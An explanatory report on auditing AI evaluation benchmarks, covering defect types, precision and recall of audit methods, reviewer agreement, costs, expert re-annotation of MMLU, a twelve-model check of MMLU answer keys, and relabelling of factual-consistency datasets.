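# Auditing AI evaluation datasets: the cost and accuracy of human, model-based and data-only methods

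## What a benchmark audit looks for and how it is scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a method for marking the responses, that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and others treat them as evidence of what the model can do. The questions and the marking both contain mistakes, and a benchmark audit is a systematic search for them.

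Mistakes in a benchmark can be large enough to change the conclusion. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. They repaired 29 problems and removed one. With the same grader, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% on the original set to 87.2% on the remaining 49 problems. So about two thirds of the model's apparent shortfall from 100% came from errors in the questions.

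### The parts of an item

Audits examine a benchmark item by item. An item is one question or task plus everything used to score it. The simplest items have a prompt (the text the model receives), an answer key (the reference answer) and a grader, which compares the response with the key. The grader may be a string comparison, a longer program or another language model used as a judge. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but free-form answers are much harder because the grader has to recognise the same answer in different notation.

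Agent tasks have more parts. An agent is a language model with tools such as a command line or a browser, and its result is often a changed file or setting. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the components of a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks: a written instruction, an environment (a packaged operating system with the software and files the task needs), a known correct solution, test code that runs after the agent stops, and limits on processor, memory and time. Any of these can be faulty, and two that are fine separately can contradict each other.

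*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a sound task. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the grader indicates success. A defect is a fault in an item that makes its score misleading, usually by breaking one of these conditions.

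### Kinds of defect

The simplest defect is a wrong answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports one in the clinical-knowledge section of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The answer marked as correct is that blood lactate falls during high-intensity exercise. It actually rises, so a model that knows this loses the mark.

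Prompts can be ambiguous. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction to sort some records where the test accepts only descending order by a secondary key that the instruction never names, so a reasonable program can fail. Prompts can also lack necessary information. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes an econometrics question that refers to "the VAR model of equation 16" but doesn't include the equation. Multiple-choice questions may also have no correct option, or several. The answer key for one formal-logic question in MMLU lists $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as right and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as wrong, although the two formulas are equivalent.

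A grader can be too strict or too lenient. In a problem about the tension in a rope from the physics benchmark PHYBench, the answer key gives $\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$, and GPT-5.6-Sol gave the equivalent $\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$. The grader scores an answer by how many edits separate it from the key, and Ansari and colleagues report that it gave this answer zero. The standard example of leniency is the airline section of τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts an empty response to them as a success. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks.

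An audit also looks for broken environments. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the desktop benchmark OSWorld that asks for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery data. A task that depends on a live website or a particular software package can also work at release and fail a few months later, so an audit of a benchmark with such tasks stays accurate only for a while. Buchanan and colleagues found this kind of drift in 43% of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that needed repair.

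The most common fault, found in 57% of those 28 tasks, was a mismatch between instruction and test. In a task called query-optimize, the test required the agent to leave every byte of the database file unchanged, but the instruction did not mention this. It's not obvious which part is at fault. The maintainers added the requirement to the instruction, but they could have relaxed the test instead. Auditors need a convention for such cases, and they use different ones. For instance, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, blame the instruction whenever a defect could belong either there or in the reference solution. A breakdown of defects by type therefore depends partly on the auditor's convention, and breakdowns from two audits may not be comparable even when their overall counts are.

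### Methods and what they need

It helps to classify audit methods by what an auditor must have in hand before starting.

| Method | Needs model answers or runs? | Who reads each item? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Only to catch grader faults | A person who knows the subject |
| Model-answer check | Yes, from one or more models | Nobody, until an item looks suspicious |
| Model inspection | Optional | A language model |
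| Response-matrix statistics | Yes, from many models | Nobody, until an item looks suspicious |
| Data-only check | No | Nobody, until an item looks suspicious |

In expert review, people with the relevant knowledge read each item and judge whether it is sound. Gema and colleagues had reviewers check, in order, whether the question is clear, whether the options are clear, whether exactly one option is right, and whether that option matches the answer key. This catches many faults, but a reviewer who sees only the question and the key can't tell that a grader accepts "7" and rejects "7.00". Finding that fault also requires looking at model responses, which is why Truong and colleagues call grading faults more costly to detect.

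In a model-answer check, the auditor compares models' answers with the key, or with each other, and looks at the items where they disagree. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applied this to saved outputs from three models on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images, and listed 134 questions on which the models' readable answers agreed on an option other than the key. Either the key is wrong or the models share a mistake, so the 134 are only candidate errors until a person has read them. The method also misses defects in items that every selected model answers "correctly", as *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, points out. It can even miss a wrong key if the models have memorised the benchmark.

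In model inspection, a model reads the benchmark's tasks alongside their answers and reports what is wrong, whereas in a model-answer check the same model would attempt the tasks itself. Tu and colleagues give the model the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script and the environment configuration, and ask it to look for contradictions among them. No agent has to attempt the task first, but if recordings of earlier attempts exist, the auditor can add them. They may expose faults that the files don't show, such as a change in the environment since release.

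Data-only checks use just the dataset's text, labels and metadata, with at most a small classifier fitted to them. Static checkers, for example, are small programs that flag hazardous syntax cheaply and give the same result every time. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends starting with them when auditing benchmarks of theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Static checkers can't check whether a formal statement captures the mathematics its author intended. The paper's next step is to have a language model check this, and then have people filter out the model's false alarms.

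Statistics on a response matrix fall between model inspection and data-only checks. A response matrix is a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 for each answer marked right and a 0 for each marked wrong. If strong models tend to fail an item and weak models tend to pass it, the item may be flawed. The calculation requires model runs, often many, but no person or model has to inspect the questions.

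### Precision, recall and the defect rate

To score an audit, one compares the items it flagged with a reference set, meaning a list of defects that the evaluators accept as real. Let $TP$ be the number of defective items the audit flags, $FP$ the number of sound items it flags by mistake, $FN$ the number of defective items it passes over, and $N$ the number of items in the dataset. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{defect rate}=\frac{TP+FN}{N}.$$

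Precision is the share of flagged items that really are defective. Recall is the share of all defective items that the audit flags.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 60 of them defective, and an automated check has 80% recall and wrongly flags 10% of sound items. It finds 48 of the 60 defects. It also flags 94 of the 940 sound items. That makes 142 flags, and the precision is 48/142, or 34%. Two flags in three are false alarms, although the check classifies 89% of the items correctly. (A check that flagged nothing would classify 94% correctly, so overall accuracy is close to useless here.)

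Now run the identical check on a benchmark where 30% of items are defective.

| | 6% defective | 30% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items | 60 | 300 |
| Defects flagged | 48 | 240 |
| Defects missed | 12 | 60 |
| Sound items flagged | 94 | 70 |
| All flags | 142 | 310 |
| Precision | 34% | 77% |
| Defective share of unflagged items | 1.4% | 8.7% |

The check has not improved at all. Writing $d$ for the defect rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the share of sound items wrongly flagged, the general relation is

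$$\text{precision}=\frac{d\,r}{d\,r+(1-d)\,f},$$

and when $d$ is small the false alarms swamp everything else. At a 6% defect rate, perfect recall would raise precision only to 39%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 51%. A precision figure from one benchmark therefore says little about the next one, or even about another part of the same one: Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions they reviewed. The last row of the table deserves a look as well. After the check has done its work on the worse benchmark, the items it left alone are still more defective than the better benchmark was to begin with.

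Some methods rank items by suspicion without setting a threshold. For these, Truong and colleagues report precision@k, the share of the $k$ most suspicious items that have real defects. This metric suits a team that can review only, say, 50 questions.

Hits can be counted by item or by root cause. A root-cause match requires the auditor to identify the actual defect, not just flag the defective item. For example, Tu and colleagues found a task in which the instruction names one data file and the reference solution reads another. An auditor who flags that task only because the time limit looks short has found the item but missed the file mismatch. Recall by root cause can be well below recall by item, so readers need to check which one a study reports.

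### Agreement between reviewers

If the reference set consists of expert judgements, it matters whether two experts would have made the same ones. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give it as

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2),$$

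where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two reviewers agree, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares that each of them marks as defective. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers each mark 60 of 1,000 items, and 30 items are marked by both. They agree on 94% of the benchmark, mostly because both leave the same 910 items unmarked. They would be expected to agree on 88.7% by chance, so kappa is 0.47. If each had marked 500 items, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

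This sensitivity is known as the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to cases where one outcome is far more common than the other, as is normal in a benchmark audit. *BenchBench* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which two raters checked machine-written test questions for fatal flaws. They agreed on 97.3% of 146 items, but Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was 0.32. Alpha was low because the raters marked five items as fatally flawed between them but agreed on only one of those. I'd hesitate to call either number wrong, but alpha is more informative about the defects.

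Vanbelle and colleagues suggest reporting agreement on positive cases separately when they are rare. In the example where each reviewer made 60 marks, this agreement is 50%, meaning that half of each reviewer's marks match the other's.

Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong. Buchanan and colleagues had two AI coding assistants classify all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and measured a kappa of 0.80 between them. As they point out, this shows that the assistants were consistent. Both could have misclassified the same tasks.

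### The reference-set problem

Calculating recall requires the total number of defects, which nobody knows. Wang and colleagues call ground truth "extremely scarce" in this field because the experts who could supply a full list are typically the people who wrote the benchmark and overlooked its defects. Sampling the unflagged items is of limited help. In the 1,000-item example, the 858 unflagged items include 12 missed defects. A random sample of 100 unflagged items would contain 1.4 of them on average, and more than a fifth of such samples would contain none.

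So studies use substitutes, most commonly expert labels, which miss the kinds of fault the experts were not looking for. The existing labels for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cover ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys but not grading faults, so a method that finds a grading fault there is counted as raising a false alarm. Truong and colleagues therefore treat those labels as a biased subset of the invalid questions. There are also often few expert labels. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested its signals on 373 MMLU questions with expert labels, of which only nine were flawed. Its best recall, 0.444, is four out of nine, and a standard 95% interval around that runs from roughly 19% to 73%.

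Another substitute is confirmation by the benchmark's authors. This is good evidence that a reported defect is real but poor evidence about recall, since authors can only confirm defects that somebody has reported, which excludes any that every auditor missed.

An audit can be scored against later fixes to the benchmark. Someone thought these defects were worth fixing, sometimes without having seen the audit. But maintainers fix only what they notice, so if the audit flags a real defect they missed, it counts as a false alarm. Wang and colleagues therefore treat precision against such a list as a lower bound. The fixes may also depend on the audit. Buchanan and colleagues report 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall against the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, but they warn that their own workflow helped to choose the repairs.

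Auditors can get around the missing list by planting errors, since they then know how many they planted. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) did this to test AI systems that review scientific papers. But a language model wrote the errors, and language models may be unusually good at spotting the kind of error they would write, so recall on planted errors could overstate recall on the errors experts care about.

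The way an audit selects questions can distort its results even when its labels are excellent. On four of their six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. For the undergraduate set UGPhysics, this meant 22 questions out of 100, and 18 of the 22 (82%) had a faulty question or answer key. The defect rate for the full 100 is at least 18%, but nobody checked the other 78. Dong and colleagues likewise audited 150 recorded failures of computer-use agents and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, which does not show how many recorded successes were wrong. Audits of this kind look only for marks that models lost unfairly, so their corrections raise scores.

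### What an audit costs

Reviewer time is the obvious expense. It depends on how many items there are, how many people read each one and how long each reading takes. Specialists also cost more than generalists.

Model calls are usually cheap by comparison. Tu and colleagues paid under 15 dollars to have five models inspect 50 bioinformatics tasks. The evaluation runs that must exist beforehand can cost much more. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark for agents, puts one full run at several days and hundreds of dollars. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models for their response-matrix statistics, which then take about a minute to compute for 1,000 questions. The cost of their method depends almost entirely on whether someone has already published the runs.

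Finally, people triage the flags, separating real defects from false alarms. The average number of flags a person must read to find one real defect is one divided by the precision, or about three in the 6% example and 1.3 in the 30% one. The time per flag also varies a lot, because a finding that cites the two contradictory lines of code is much quicker to judge than a bare item number. If a team skipped triage and deleted every flagged item in the 6% example, it would remove 94 sound questions along with 48 bad ones.

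## MMLU: expert re-annotation and a check by twelve models

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020. Its test set has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, and a model's score is the share of questions where its choice matches the answer key, so random guessing scores about 25%. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions from freely available online sources. They left little record of their process, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer in the key came from the source or from a copying mistake.

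Before anyone had counted MMLU's errors, the forum post *Broken Benchmark* passed on a YouTube channel's examples of missing context and wrong answers, and one commenter guessed that the benchmark had 1–2% label noise. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts re-annotate 5,700 of the questions, which showed that the guess was about right for wrong answer keys but far too low for defects in general. They released the re-annotated set, MMLU-Redux, in 2024 and published the paper in 2025. Later audits have used MMLU-Redux as a reference set.

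### The annotation protocol

The experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject. For each question, the annotator went through a fixed sequence of checks and stopped at the first failure. Adding up the paper's counts by subject gives these totals:

| Check, in order | Label if the question fails | Found in 5,700 | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question clear and complete? | Bad question clarity | 132 | 2.47% |
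| Are the options clear, distinct and relevant? | Bad options clarity | 25 | 0.44% |
| Is at least one option correct? | No correct answer | 35 | 0.62% |
| Is only one option correct? | Multiple correct answers | 39 | 1.54% |
| Does the key give that option? | Wrong answer key | 107 | 1.42% |
| | All defects | 338 | 6.49% |

Because the annotator stops at the first failure, a question that is both unclear and wrongly keyed counts only as unclear. The count of 107 wrong keys is therefore a minimum.

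The last three checks require the annotator to know the answer. Annotators first searched the web for the exact question. If they found it, they used their own expertise to decide whether to accept the source's answer. If they didn't, they looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites or from bodies such as the World Health Organization. An annotator who was still unsure marked the question as needing more expertise.

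Tracing questions to their sources exposed many copying errors. Many of the wrong Virology answer keys are for fairly simple questions, which suggests that the answers were copied incorrectly from the original source, usually the textbook *Human Virology*. In College Chemistry, copying errors in some questions that originally ran over several lines turned part of the question into option A and dropped option D. But sources can conflict. On a question about how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013, Our World in Data supports MMLU's key, while Transparency International's survey contradicts it.

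Gema and colleagues don't report how many hours the annotation took. They did it themselves, and the paper's checklist gives "N/A" for pay. If each question took five minutes, which is only a guess, the 5,700 questions took 475 hours, and all of MMLU would take about 1,170 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* calls manual review of modern benchmarks prohibitively expensive and gives MMLU as an example. That seems too strong for a benchmark this widely used, although the work needs specialists from dozens of fields, which makes it harder to organise than seven months of work by one person.

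### Defect rates and agreement

The experts found defects in 338 of 5,700 questions, or 5.9%. The estimate for all of MMLU is higher because the subjects differ in size. If subject $s$ has $N_s$ questions and a defect rate of $d_s$ in its sample, then

$$\hat d=\frac{\sum_s N_s d_s}{\sum_s N_s}=6.49\%.$$

This corresponds to about 912 defective questions. Professional Law accounts for 276 of them, since it has 1,534 questions and 18 of the 100 sampled were defective. Allowing for sampling error, the overall rate is between roughly 5.5% and 7.4%. Most of that uncertainty also comes from Professional Law, so a team that wanted a better estimate would do best to annotate more of its questions first.

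Virology has the highest defect rate, at 57%, followed by Logical Fallacies at 26% and College Chemistry at 25%. The experts found no defects in nine subjects. Virology and College Chemistry together contain half of the wrong keys in the sample, but they are small subjects, so wrong keys make up 32% of the defects the experts found and only 22% of the defects estimated for MMLU as a whole. The typical MMLU defect is an unclear question or one with several right answers.

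Three annotators labelled the same questions in five of the worst subjects to measure agreement. Cohen's kappa on whether a question has any defect was 1.0 for Formal Logic, 0.95 for College Chemistry, 0.71 for Logical Fallacies, 0.67 for Virology and 0.64 for Human Sexuality. Kappa was highest in the two subjects where an annotator can often derive the answer. There is no figure for the other 52 subjects, most of which have few defects, which tends to lower kappa.

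Removing the defective questions changes some rankings. Gema and colleagues took model scores from HELM, a public leaderboard. In Virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all questions, which placed it 16th on the whole leaderboard and eighth among the ten models that were also ranked on the sound questions. On the sound questions, it scored 93% and tied for first among those ten. Only 43 sound Virology questions remain, and the models in first place answered just one more correctly than those in fifth.

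Another of the paper's examples can't be right as printed. It gives GPT-4's score on Human Sexuality as 91% on all 131 questions and 43% on the 83 sound ones. The first score means about 12 mistakes in total, and the second means 47 on the sound questions alone, so the two scores can't come from the same set of answers.

### Automatic detection with 2024 models

Gema and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the experts' job. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B each question with its options and key, and asked for a verdict of "ok" or "not ok". They tried a plain instruction, a prompt that walks through the annotators' checks, a prompt with two examples of each kind of error, and a combination of the last two. One of their measures was F2, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and gives more weight to recall:

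$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}.$$

Of these prompts, the combined one run on Claude 3 Opus did best, with a recall of 48.9% and an F2 of 40.3%. Llama-3-70B with the plain instruction had a recall of 10.1% and an F2 of 9.5%. By comparison, marking all 5,700 questions as "not ok" would give an F2 of 24%.

The authors then added five passages retrieved from Wikipedia or a collection of web text. With Wikipedia passages and the plain instruction, Claude 3 Opus reached a recall of 82.6%, but its F2 rose only to 41.9% because it raised so many false alarms. The reported scores imply a precision of very roughly 17%, or about one real defect in six flags. The authors also fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, on curated data. They concluded that Claude 3 Opus with retrieval was the most accurate approach but still insufficient for producing a high-quality dataset.

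These results are now mainly of historical interest. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a newer study instead has them answer the questions without seeing the answer key.

### Twelve models against the key

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint on this approach that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder posted on 1 December 2026. Yue and Vance had twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, answer 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 of the questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one.

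One of the 69 questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports.

MMLU-Redux already accounted for 34 of the 69 disputes. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six questions unresolved. So the key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and precision is at least

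$$\frac{63}{69}=91\%.$$

The figure would be 100% if the six open cases also turned out to have wrong keys. The models' shared answer was also a good replacement for the key, matching the human judgement in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, experts chose a different option.

For recall, Yue and Vance used the 85 keys in their comparison that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. All twelve models opposed only 34 of these, which gives

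$$\frac{34}{85}=40\%,$$

with a 95% interval of about 30% to 51%. The other 51 wrong keys went undetected. It would be a mistake to add the 29 new discoveries to both the numerator and the denominator, which would raise recall to 55%. Those 29 are in the list only because the models found them, and nobody has looked equally hard for the wrong keys that the models missed.

The 40% also applies only to wrong keys, which make up 107 of the 338 defects in MMLU-Redux. A check that found 40% of the wrong keys and nothing else would find about 13% of all defects, or 9% when weighted by subject size.

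In return, the twelve-model check requires people to read only 69 questions to find 63 wrong keys, though the models have to produce about 65,000 answers. The MMLU-Redux annotators read 53 questions for each wrong key they found, or 17 for each defect of any kind.

The comparison may also show how many wrong keys the experts missed. EconoTimes does not say whether all 5,406 questions come from the 5,700 in MMLU-Redux. If they do, the experts had found only 34 of the 63 wrong keys that the models found, a recall of 54%. Assuming that experts and models miss wrong keys independently, the estimated total is $85\times 63/34\approx 158$. The true number would probably be higher, because blatant errors are easier for both to find, which increases the overlap.

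### Strict and loose votes

Requiring all twelve models to agree lowers recall, because a question with a wrong key stays off the list if even one model chooses that key or makes another mistake. Suppose each model finds the right answer to such a question with probability $a$, independently of the others. All twelve then find it with probability $a^{12}$. Even if $a$ is 0.93, this is only 0.42, close to the recall that Yue and Vance measured.

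A sound question gets onto the list only if all twelve models make the same mistake. This would almost never happen if their mistakes were independent. Models do share mistakes, but Yue and Vance found at most six such cases among more than 5,000 sound questions, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. At a rate of 2%, there would be more than 100 false alarms, outnumbering the 63 real errors.

Allowing some dissenting votes would raise the low recall. In the same simple model with $a=0.93$, requiring only eleven of the twelve votes raises recall from 42% to 80%, and requiring only ten raises it to 95%. The real gain would be smaller because some questions are harder than others and models tend to fail together on the hard ones, so allowing one dissenting vote doesn't recover those questions.

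Precision falls as the rule loosens, and a study of medical questions gives some evidence of how far. *From Small to Large* (2026) examined 94 questions that a different set of twelve models all missed, with at least eight choosing the same option. Claude Opus 5.5 judged each key without seeing the models' answers, and a second model-based reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every objection. The objection survived for 59 of the 94 questions (63%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 91% for MMLU, because the subject is different, a model did the judging and the 59 include ambiguous questions and outdated keys. Still, about a third of the questions on this list would be false alarms.

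Of the same audit's 125 surviving objections, 60 concerned questions on which the four leading models gave different answers, so a unanimity rule would have missed them. The alternative is to read every question on which those four models disagreed, but there were 445, more than seven for each defect. Claude Opus 5.5 also checked 60 random questions on which all twelve models had matched the answer key, and objected to none.

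On MMLU itself, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* shows the same trade-off with a different signal. Its authors replaced the wrong options in each question with city names, which should make the keyed answer obvious, and flagged questions that models still got wrong. Among the questions with expert labels, this method flagged only two, both among the nine known defects. Adding the flags of a small language model that checked questions for clarity raised the total to 11, including four of the nine defects, so precision fell from 100% to 36%.

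Model confidence can be used to adjust flagging more finely than vote counts. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) flag a question when two models both reject the key and are both confident in their own answers. They estimate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, adjusted to match how often the model is right. As they lowered the required confidence, they flagged more MMLU questions and precision fell steadily. GPT-4o, not a person, judged which flags were correct, but the same pattern appeared on the image benchmark ImageNet, where human annotators checked 1,000 flagged images. An auditor could therefore rank questions by how many models reject the key and how confident they are, then review them in that order until there are too few defects to be worth the time. Response-matrix statistics, which other researchers have tried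 on subsets of MMLU, can also produce such a ranking.

### Why ambiguous questions escape

Unclear questions are the most common defect in MMLU, and a unanimity rule is badly suited to finding them. If a question has two reasonable readings, the key follows one of them, and each model independently has an even chance of picking either, the chance that all twelve pick the other is 1 in 4,096. Models may also pick the intended reading and agree with the key even though the question is unclear. For example, a Professional Law question that doesn't name a jurisdiction is defective, but a model that answers under US law will usually give the expected answer.

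The check misses questions with several correct options for a similar reason. The keyed option is one of the correct ones, so a model can choose it without making a mistake. If even one model does, the twelve no longer all disagree with the key, and the question isn't flagged.

Models tend to choose an option even when none is correct, which makes such questions harder to catch. *When All Options Are Wrong* (2024) tested models on arithmetic and MMLU questions with no correct option. The performance of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash fell by more than 50%, even though some prompts warned that the answer might not be among the options. Those models are old, and newer ones may object more readily, but a check that records only a letter from A to D gives them no way to do so. To find these defects, an auditor has to ask the model whether the question is sound, which is model inspection rather than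 a model-answer check.

### Could the models share a mistake?

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they could all have learned the same false claim. Their errors are known to be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this on HELM's MMLU data, which covers 71 models and about 14,000 questions, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. The rate was about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and it rose with the models' accuracy. For questions about images, *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* reports a rate of 64–74%, compared with 26–27% after shuffling the answers between questions.

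Some of this agreement comes from wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are recorded as making the same mistake. MMLU has an estimated 200 wrong keys. A model that misses 10% of the questions has about 1,400 recorded errors, and up to one in seven of them could be due to wrong keys. The share is larger for better models, which may partly explain why accurate models appear to make more similar mistakes.

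But models can also agree because they share habits of guessing, even when a question has no true answer. In *Shared Imagination*, one model wrote multiple-choice questions about invented concepts and chose the "correct" answers. Other models that had never seen this material chose the same answers surprisingly often.

Using models from three companies helps with this less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then they both accept a false claim at the rate

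$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Using simple classifiers that read models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If two models each had an error rate of 10%, they would share an error on 4.2% of false claims at the first correlation and 3.3% at the second, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The measured rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Lower error rates matter at least as much as variety, so an auditor shouldn't add a weak model just because it comes from a different company.

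These figures are for pairs of models, and many models choose the same wrong answer much less often. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. All 37 missed the same 160 of its more than 12,000 questions, but at least 36 chose the same wrong option on only seven. In six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or several options were correct. The seventh appears to be a real mistake shared by the models.

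If the human judgements are right, mistakes shared by the twelve models could have produced at most six false alarms, one for each unresolved question. The models also shared a wrong answer on two of the 63 resolved questions, but those flags were still correct because the key was also wrong. The 34 wrong keys known from MMLU-Redux are the most certain, because the experts found them without seeing these models' answers. The other 29 are somewhat less certain. Yue and Vance selected those questions because the twelve models' answers differed from the key, and knowing this could sway a reviewer in a doubtful case. A reviewer who saw only the question and its options would give stronger confirmation.

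Shared training data may do more harm to recall. MMLU has been public for years, and the check misses a wrong key if even one of the twelve models has memorised it. Gema and colleagues suspected memorisation because in Professional Law and Formal Logic, models matched the key on defective questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. However, most of the defective questions in both subjects have several correct options, so a model could also match the key without having seen it. EconoTimes gives no breakdown of the 51 wrong keys that the twelve models did not unanimously oppose, so it is unclear how many were missed because a model had memorised the key and how many because a model made a mistake.

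## Factual-consistency datasets: experts, crowd workers and language models compared on price

Neither MMLU audit includes the cost of its human review. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compares experts, crowd workers and language models on the same data, and includes the costs of the crowd workers and the models. Crowd workers are people paid to do small tasks online, in this case through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

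### The task and the procedure

In a factual-consistency dataset, each example pairs a source text with a second text, which should be labeled "consistent" if everything in it follows from the source and "inconsistent" otherwise. Nahum and colleagues took four datasets from TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets labeled this way. MNBM pairs news articles with machine-written summaries, BEGIN pairs Wikipedia passages with chatbot replies, VitaminC pairs Wikipedia sentences with claims, and PAWS pairs sentences with automatically generated paraphrases. In one BEGIN example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016 and the reply says that she is the nominee in 2016, but the original label was incorrectly "inconsistent".

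Nahum and colleagues sampled 160 examples from each of the four datasets. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, labelled all 640 examples using four differently worded prompts. Each answer came with a probability, and averaging the eight probabilities for an example gave a joint label and a confidence in it. The intended procedure has experts re-examine only the examples where the models confidently disagree with the original label, but in this study they reviewed every disagreement, however weak, to test how much the models' confidence matters. The reported disagreement rates imply 182 such examples, although the paper's agreement figures for the experts cover 222.

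Two of the paper's authors were the experts. Each labelled the examples alone and in random order, without seeing the original label or the models' label. They then discussed their disagreements. Where the models agreed with the original label, nobody checked it and it counted as correct.

Hiding the labels matters because suggestions sway people. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled texts with or without a model's suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions often adopted them but didn't work any faster. When the researchers scored models against these assisted labels, F1 (which combines precision and recall) rose by up to 0.56 for some labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a compromise in which annotators see the model's output only after giving their own judgement.

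Nahum's experts couldn't favour the models in this way, but they could still be unsure. With only two possible labels, an expert who guesses will choose the models' label about half the time.

### Errors, agreement and price

The table gives the main results. The prices and times per label come from dividing the paper's totals by the number of labels.

| Measure | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong original labels | MNBM | 27 of 160 (16.9%) |
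| | BEGIN | 34 of 160 (21.2%) |
| | VitaminC | 13 of 160 (8.1%) |
| | PAWS | 10 of 160 (6.2%) |
| Share of disputed labels that were wrong | Any model confidence | 46% |
| | Model confidence above 95% | More than two thirds |
| Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) | Experts, before and after discussion | 0.49 and 0.85 |
| | Crowd workers | 0.07 |
| | GPT-4 with four prompts | 0.71 |
| | PaLM 2 with four prompts | 0.75 |
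| | Four different models | 0.52 |
| Price per label | Experts | Not reported |
| | Crowd workers | $0.48 |
| | GPT-4 | $0.007 |
| | PaLM 2 | $0.0002 |
| Time per label | Experts | Not reported |
| | Crowd workers | 3 minutes |
| | GPT-4 or PaLM 2 | 0.75 seconds |

Fleiss's kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Before their discussion, the experts agreed with each other less than GPT-4's answers to four prompts did, but the experts labelled mainly disputed examples, which are harder. On the disputed examples alone, kappa falls to 0.57 for GPT-4 and to 0.39 for the four different models. GPT-4's kappa measures how consistently one model answers four wordings of the same question, so it is weak evidence of accuracy.

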